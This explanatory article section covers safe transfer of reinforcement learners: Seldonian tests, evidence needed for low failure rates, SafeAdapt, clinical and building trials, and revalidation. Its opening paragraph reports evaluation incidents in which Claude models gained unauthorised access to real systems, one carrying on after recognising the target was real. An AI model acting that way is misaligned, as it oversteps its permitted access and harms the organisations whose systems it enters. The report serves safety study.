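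Developers can also be wrong about which environment they are testing in. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (30 July 2026) describes tests of its Claude models that the company believed had no internet connection but that did, because of a misunderstanding with an outside partner. In a review of 141,006 runs, the company found six in which a model had gained unauthorised access to real systems, affecting three organisations. Anthropic's instructions had told the models that they were in a simulation, so they mistook real systems for simulated ones, the reverse of a simbox agent's mistake. The tests therefore measured how the models behave on a real network when told it is fake, instead of how they behave in the closed environment the developers meant to use. Claude Opus 4.7 eventually recognised that its target was real and carried on.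 Claude Mythos 5 considered the possibility but convinced itself that everything was still simulated. A newer research model stopped when it concluded that its target was real, although it had already broken in. Anthropic thinks the pattern may mean that more advanced models respond better, but warns that three isolated incidents are not a controlled comparison.

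## How can a learner be checked while it learns in the new environment?

When neither a proof nor a simulator can show how a learner will behave in its new environment, people have to test it there. The installer in the stone house did this informally, with the old thermostat as a backup. More formal methods specify in advance what evidence a new policy needs before it takes over, or limit how far the learner may change. The drawback of all these methods is that the evidence comes from real houses, patients and machines, where a failed test can mean a cold family or a broken robot.

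### A learner that can refuse to change

In *Preventing undesirable behavior of intelligent machines* (2019), Philip Thomas and colleagues described a general design for learners with a built-in safety test. They called such algorithms Seldonian, after Hari Seldon, a character in Isaac Asimov's novels. The designer first defines a measure g of the unwanted behaviour, scaled so that g(π) ≤ 0 means that policy π is acceptable. She also chooses a small probability δ, such as 5%. If the algorithm a returns the policy a(D) after receiving data D, it must satisfy

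P( g(a(D)) ≤ 0 ) ≥ 1 − δ

The probability is over the data the algorithm might receive, so the claim is about the learner, not any one policy.

A typical Seldonian algorithm splits its data into two parts and uses the first to choose a promising candidate policy. It then uses the second to calculate the worst plausible value of g for that candidate, at confidence 1 − δ. If that value is acceptable, the algorithm returns the candidate. Otherwise it returns "no solution found", and the old policy stays in use.

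The second part has to be fresh because the algorithm chose the candidate for doing well on the first part. If 20 candidate policies each make a robot fall in 10% of its runs, and the robot tries each policy 20 times, there is a more than 90% chance that at least one policy will have no falls. That policy is no safer than the others, and only new runs will show this.

One example in the 2019 paper was a learner that adjusted insulin doses for simulated patients with type 1 diabetes. It could replace the existing dosing policy only if it had enough evidence that the new one would not make dangerously low blood sugar more common.

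This design suits reuse well because the test moves with the algorithm. Its guarantee can limit falls directly, whereas a class-wide regret bound limits lost reward. The guarantee holds in the new environment if the data come from there and the environment doesn't change between the test and later use. But the old policy runs while the data accumulate, and keeps running if every candidate fails, so it has to be tolerable in the new environment. The stone house's old thermostat can serve as that policy, but a robot in a building where no trusted policy exists has no fallback.

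### How much evidence a low failure rate takes

The simplest safety test is to run the candidate policy n times and accept it only if it never fails. A policy that fails in a fraction p of its runs passes with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. If p is the highest acceptable failure rate and δ is the acceptable chance of passing a policy that exceeds it, the engineer needs enough runs that (1 − p)ⁿ ≤ δ.

| Highest acceptable failure rate | Runs needed if δ = 5% | Runs needed if δ = 0.1% |
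|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 66 |
| 1% | 299 | 688 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 6,905 |
| 0.01% | 29,956 | 69,075 |

Each tenfold cut in the acceptable failure rate needs about ten times as many runs. Raising the confidence level adds far fewer, since cutting δ by a factor of 50 only a little more than doubles the number. If a run of the heating controller lasts one day, showing that the house gets too cold on fewer than 1% of days takes most of a year, and showing the same for 0.1% takes more than eight years.

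The test also rejects many good policies. A policy that fails in 0.5% of its runs, half the 1% limit, has only a 22% chance of completing 299 runs without a failure.

A learner that keeps improving needs a new test for every candidate. If it proposes a bad candidate each week for a year, and each has a 5% chance of passing, the chance that at least one passes is about 93%. The designer can keep the chance for the whole year to at most 5% by dividing that 5% among the 52 tests. Each test then gets about 0.1%, so the last column of the table applies.

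### Testing a policy without running it

Judging the candidate on data from the old policy can reduce the harm from these tests. In 2015, Thomas, Georgios Theocharous and Mohammad Ghavamzadeh used this idea in a method called high-confidence policy improvement. It relies on importance sampling, which weights each recorded run by how likely the candidate is to produce it relative to the old policy.

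The delivery robot that a supervisor keeps stopping makes a simple case. In its new building the direct route earns 0.5 on average and the detour 0.8. If the old policy takes the direct route 10% of the time, 1,000 trips contain about 100 direct ones. A candidate that would take the direct route 90% of the time is nine times as likely to make such a trip, so each counts nine times, and each detour counts one ninth. The estimate for the candidate is

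(100 × 9 × 0.5 + 900 × 1/9 × 0.8) / 1,000 = 0.53

The old policy earns 0.77, so the learner can reject the candidate without sending the robot on a single trip under it.

Weighting trips this way requires more data. With rewards between 0 and 1, a standard bound, Hoeffding's inequality, requires 600 trips under a policy to guarantee, with 95% confidence, that its true average is no more than 0.05 below the observed one. If some trips count nine times, the weighted rewards range from 0 to 9 and the same bound requires 81 times as many trips, about 48,500. Sharper bounds require fewer, but weights multiply over a run, so ten choices in a row with a weight of nine each give that run a weight of about 3.5 billion. In practice, a learner can approve only candidates that behave much like the old policy, and it can't judge actions that the old policy never takes.

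### Keeping every update inside a safe region

A learner that has already learned a safe policy can become unsafe while adapting to a new task. *SAFEADAPT* (Anisimov, Belardinelli and Wicker, 2026) proposes restricting the updates to the policy. It compares this method with several others, including SPoRt, which limits how much more likely any action can become under the new policy than under the old one.

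SPoRt's guarantee weakens as runs get longer. If an update can make each action at most 1.1 times as likely, it can make any particular 50-step run at most 1.1⁵⁰, or about 117, times as likely. A policy that fails in 0.1% of its runs could then fail in up to 11.7% of them after the update. At 100 steps, the limit is over 100% and therefore meaningless.

SafeAdapt limits the network's parameters instead. It has three steps:

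1. The engineer labels every combination of state and action that could lead straight to harm in the source environment. On Frozen Lake, these are the moves towards a hole from a square next to it. From the labels, a program lists the safe actions in each dangerous state.
2. The program looks for the largest "box" around the trained network's parameters, with an upper and lower limit for each one, such that every network inside the box prefers a safe action in every listed state.
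3. The policy trains on the new task with PPO. After each update, any parameter that has left the box moves back to its nearest limit.

The box contains infinitely many networks, so the program passes ranges of numbers through the network instead of testing each one. If a weight lies between 0.9 and 1.1, a bias between −0.1 and 0.1, and the input is 2, the output must lie between 1.7 and 2.3. Doing this for each layer gives limits that hold for every network in the box.

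The program then checks the total probability that the network gives to safe actions. If there are M safe actions and their total is above M / (1 + M), the network's most probable action is safe. For example, with three safe actions and one unsafe one, the threshold is 3/4. Above it, at least one safe action has a probability greater than 1/4, while the unsafe one has a probability below 1/4.

Anisimov and colleagues trained agents on one frozen lake and adapted them to another with the holes in different places. They compared SafeAdapt with ordinary PPO fine-tuning and with elastic weight consolidation (EWC), which penalises changes to the parameters that mattered most for the old task. The table shows averages over ten training runs.

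| Method | Dangerous states on the old lake with a safe choice | Safe runs on the old lake | Reward on the new lake (highest possible 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 88% | 10% | 1.00 |
| EWC | 94% | 60% | 1.00 |
| SafeAdapt | 100% | 100% | 1.00 |

All three methods learned the new lake perfectly, so no one could have seen from their scores there that two of them had become dangerous on the old lake. A policy that chose well in 88% of the dangerous squares still fell in nine runs out of ten, because the few bad choices lay on its path. In a second game, where the agent collects apples and some are poisoned, fine-tuning and EWC again made unsafe choices in about 7% of the dangerous states, but never in states that they reached during a run. The certificate made no difference to the agents' behaviour there. On larger lakes, SafeAdapt stayed safe on the old task, but at the largest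 size, 8 by 8 squares, it did slightly worse on the new one.

The certificate covers only the source environment. It would help if a robot worked in two flats and had to stay safe in the first while it learned the second. It would not keep the cleaning robot out of the baby's room, because that room was empty in the first flat and nobody labelled entering it as unsafe. The engineer could add that label now and compute a new box for the second flat, but she would need a policy that is already safe there to put at the centre of the box.

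Anyone who can list the unsafe actions could also block them with a shield, a program that replaces an unsafe action before it takes place. Anisimov and colleagues object that a shield can keep people from noticing that the policy has forgotten how to behave. What the policy learns under a shield also depends on whether each update uses the action the learner chose or the one the shield substituted.

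SafeAdapt also requires a finite number of states and actions, so that the program can check every dangerous state. Its certificate assumes that the agent always takes its most probable action, but PPO samples actions from the policy's probabilities during training. If only one action is safe in a state, a policy can pass with just over half its probability on that action, and a robot sampling from that policy could make an unsafe move almost half the time.

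### A learned measure of progress

In *Certificate-Guided Evaluation of Reinforcement Learning Generalization*, Subramanian, Žikelić and Bansal (2026) tried to measure how well agents cope with tasks they haven't seen. They studied families of tasks in which the agent has to reach a goal and avoid obstacles, and each task shifts the start or the goal a little further. For example, a car might have to park one metre further left each time.

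Their certificate is a function that gives a number to each state in each task, much like the height of a staircase leading down to the goal. It has to meet four conditions on a set of example runs:

- The number is never negative in a safe state.
- It falls by at least a fixed amount at every step until the agent reaches the goal.
- It is lower in each task than in the one before.
- It is negative in every unsafe state.

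A number that falls by a fixed amount at each step and can't go below zero has to stop falling after finitely many steps, and it can stop only at the goal. An example run that meets the conditions therefore reaches the goal without hitting anything.

Subramanian and colleagues trained a neural network to approximate this function, using successful and failed runs from a planning program. On a simulated car, they used the first five tasks for training and the next 15 for testing. They ran policies from several learning algorithms on the test tasks and measured the share of states in which each run broke a condition. Algorithms with fewer violations solved more of the unseen tasks, on the car and on two kinds of robot arm. Standard learners, including PPO, did badly throughout. With obstacles, some runs broke a condition in over 90% of their states, even with algorithms designed to generalise.

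The correlation supports using the violation rate to rank algorithms on tasks like these. But part of the correlation arises because Subramanian and colleagues count every step after a collision as a violation. A run that crashes early therefore has a high violation rate, and it also fails the task by definition.

The proof covers only the example runs. On new tasks, the network has to extend a pattern it learned from the first five, and it may do so badly. If each task takes ten steps and each step lowers the number by 1, five tasks lower it by 50 and 20 tasks lower it by 200. Training on five tasks doesn't teach the network to start the number as high as 200. A good policy could then break the conditions on later tasks, as could one that safely takes a roundabout path.

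An engineer also has to run the agent on the new tasks to get a violation rate, and by then she can see whether it reached the goal. The certificate adds a record of the states where things started to go wrong, which may help her fix the policy. It does not give a violation rate below which a policy is safe to use.

### Learning from people who brush their teeth

Medical researchers have run learners on patients under strict rules. *A Deployed Online Reinforcement Learning Algorithm In An Oral Health Clinical Trial* (Trella, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes Oralytics, a phone app that works with an electric toothbrush. Twice a day, about an hour before a person usually brushes, a learner decides whether to send an encouraging message. Its reward depends on how well the person brushes, with a deduction for messages likely to make later ones less effective.

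The designers worked on the learner before any trial patient used it. They had records of 32 people's brushing over 28 days from an earlier study, and advice from dental and behavioural experts, according to *Designing Reinforcement Learning Algorithms for Digital Interventions* (2022). Nobody in the earlier study had received messages, so the records could show how people brush but not how they respond to messages, which the designers could learn only from the trial. They tried a pilot version on ten people in spring 2023.

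The main trial ran from September 2023 to July 2024 with 79 patients from dental clinics in Los Angeles. The learner made 140 decisions for each patient over 70 days. It used a form of Thompson sampling, which sends a message with roughly the probability that the message will help. If the learner estimates the benefit at 0.5 units, give or take 1, that probability is 69%. If more data narrow the uncertainty to 0.25 units, the probability rises to 98%.

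With only 140 decisions per person, learning separately for each patient would have been slow. Suppose that a message improves brushing by 5 seconds on average and that brushing time typically varies by 60 seconds between sessions. With 70 sessions with a message and 70 without, chance alone shifts one person's estimate by about 10 seconds, twice the size of the effect. Combining data from 72 people reduces that error to just over 1 second. Trella and colleagues therefore trained one shared policy on everybody's data, although they expected people to differ. About five patients joined every two weeks, so the first arrivals got a policy based mostly on the designers' assumptions, and later ones benefited from the data already collected.

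The trial's funding rules required the team to register the treatment, including the learner, in advance. They could not change its code whenever it did something odd, so they planned for problems beforehand. The learner updated its policy only on Sunday mornings. Each morning it sent every phone a schedule for the next 70 days, so that a patient whose phone lost its connection would still get messages. If the software failed to build a schedule, it chose each message by the equivalent of a coin toss. If some data were missing or corrupted, it stored them but did not learn from them.

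*Monitoring Fidelity of Online Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Clinical Trials* (Trella, Nahum-Shani and colleagues, 2024) reports that the trial's staff checked every day whether any patient was getting too many or too few messages, and called in the engineers if so. The learner also deliberately kept some randomness in its choices so that researchers could later use importance sampling to estimate how other policies would have done. This would be impossible for any situation in which the learner always sent a message.

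These precautions catch faults in the software but don't show whether the learner is learning the right thing. The monitoring paper concludes that an online learner can be validated only after the trial ends. The software checks were also imperfect, and an engineering fault spoiled the stored data of seven patients (9%), leaving 72 in the analysis.

The trial is a good model for in-situ transfer partly because its risks were small. The worst thing the learner could do was send a useless message or fail to send a useful one, and an ethics board had approved the study. The results also come from the kind of patients the app is for, so they are better evidence about the next group of patients than test-bed results could be. The team planned a second phase for spring 2025 that would compare the app with a control group.

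### Cooling and heating real buildings

Mistakes by a learner that runs a building's cooling are more expensive. *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Jerry Luo, Cosmin Paduraru and colleagues, 2022) describes such a system. After using learning systems to cool Google's data centres, Google and DeepMind ran live experiments in two other facilities with Trane Technologies, which makes building controls. The learner used about 9% less energy at one and about 13% less at the other.

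This is one of the clearest cases of a team moving its methods from one real setting to another, and the methods had to be changed for the new one. Luo and colleagues list three main difficulties: learning from records of how the buildings had run before, staying within operating limits, and measuring the savings. Savings are hard to measure because a building's energy use depends on the weather and on how many people are in it. A controller that takes over in a cool week will seem to save energy even if it does nothing useful. A simulator can replay the same week under the old and new controllers, but a real building can't. Two sites are also too few to show what a third would save.

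Taboga, Veilleux and colleagues (2026) make a larger comparison in *Building2Building*, though only in simulation. They trained PPO from scratch on each of 100 houses. They also trained one policy on many other houses and ran it in the same 100 without further training. A third version worked like the second but also received a few facts about each house, such as its floor area and year built.

The policies trained for each house did best and were consistent across all 100 houses. Giving the shared policy facts about the houses helped, but with or without them, it kept the temperature near its target in most houses and failed badly in a few. Reusing the learning algorithm worked better here than reusing a policy.

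However, Taboga and colleagues trained the 100 fresh learners in simulated copies of the same houses where they tested them. This avoided the main drawback of in-situ transfer, because no occupants were left cold while PPO explored. The houses also all came from one generator, which imitates homes in Québec, and each learner only had to hold a constant temperature, whatever the energy bill. Success in 100 such houses doesn't show that PPO would work as well in an office.

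In another experiment, Taboga and colleagues trained a single policy for a million steps on four types of commercial building. The policy beat a conventional controller in only some of 20 new buildings. At one decision every 15 minutes, a million steps would take more than 28 years in a single real building.

Like the can-collecting robot's penalty, an energy penalty that suits a small house may be the wrong size elsewhere. In a warehouse, it may far outweigh the comfort part of the reward. Taboga and colleagues deal with this by scaling both parts according to the building type and a baseline controller's results. An engineer could do the same in a real building, but she would first need to run a conventional controller there and measure its results. Taboga and colleagues also cite a review of more than 100 field trials of advanced building control, which found inconsistent savings and little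 reporting of installation costs.

### What has to be checked again

Developers can't repeat every test after every change, so they need a rule for which changes invalidate old evidence. *Safe Embodied AI for Long-horizon Tasks* (Kim, Park and colleagues, 2026), a survey of robots that handle objects, calls on researchers to make these revalidation boundaries explicit. According to the survey, developers face the question of what to retest whenever the robot, its sensors, its possible actions, its training data or its policy changes.

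Some safety claims are likely to carry over to a new environment better than others. A general habit such as keeping away from people may carry over to a new robot. A limit on where the arm may go depends on the robot's shape and sensor calibration, so an engineer has to work it out again. Claims about contact force are the least likely to carry over, because they depend on how soft the gripper is and how strong the motors are. For example, one system stops a trial if the contact force stays above 30 newtons for three steps in a row. That force may be harmless with a padded gripper but enough to crack a plate with a steel one.

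The monitors that watch a robot also need new tests, as Kim and colleagues point out, because a failure detector tuned for one task and set of sensors may not work for another. If a detector catches 90% of failures, raises a false alarm in 5% of good runs, and one run in 100 fails, then in 1,000 runs it will catch nine failures and raise about 50 false alarms. If different lighting in the new building raises the false alarm rate to 20%, the detector will raise almost 200 false alarms while catching the same nine failures, and the staff will probably start to ignore it.

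Kim and colleagues also recommend recording more than whether the robot finished its task. A score based only on finished tasks would rank a robot that stacks all the plates but nearly drops one above a robot that notices a bad grip and stops, even though the second robot acted more safely. They suggest logging accidents, near misses, unnecessary interventions and late handovers to people.

Practitioners of assurance engineering write safety cases, which can inform the overall decision to use a system. A safety case gives the evidence for each claim about the system and the conditions under which the claim holds. Kim and colleagues want developers to keep updating the safety case after a robot starts work.

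Revalidating a learner that trains on the job after every policy change would be impractical, because its policy may change every week or every second. The safety case then has to be about the learning algorithm: how often it updates, which limits its policies can't cross, and what takes over when it fails. The Oralytics team registered much of this before their first patient joined. Developers could write a similar argument for a training run of a large AI model and list the assumptions that would stop the run if they proved false. Anthropic's cybersecurity tests relied on one such assumption, that the models had no internet connection, which somebody could have checked before the first run.
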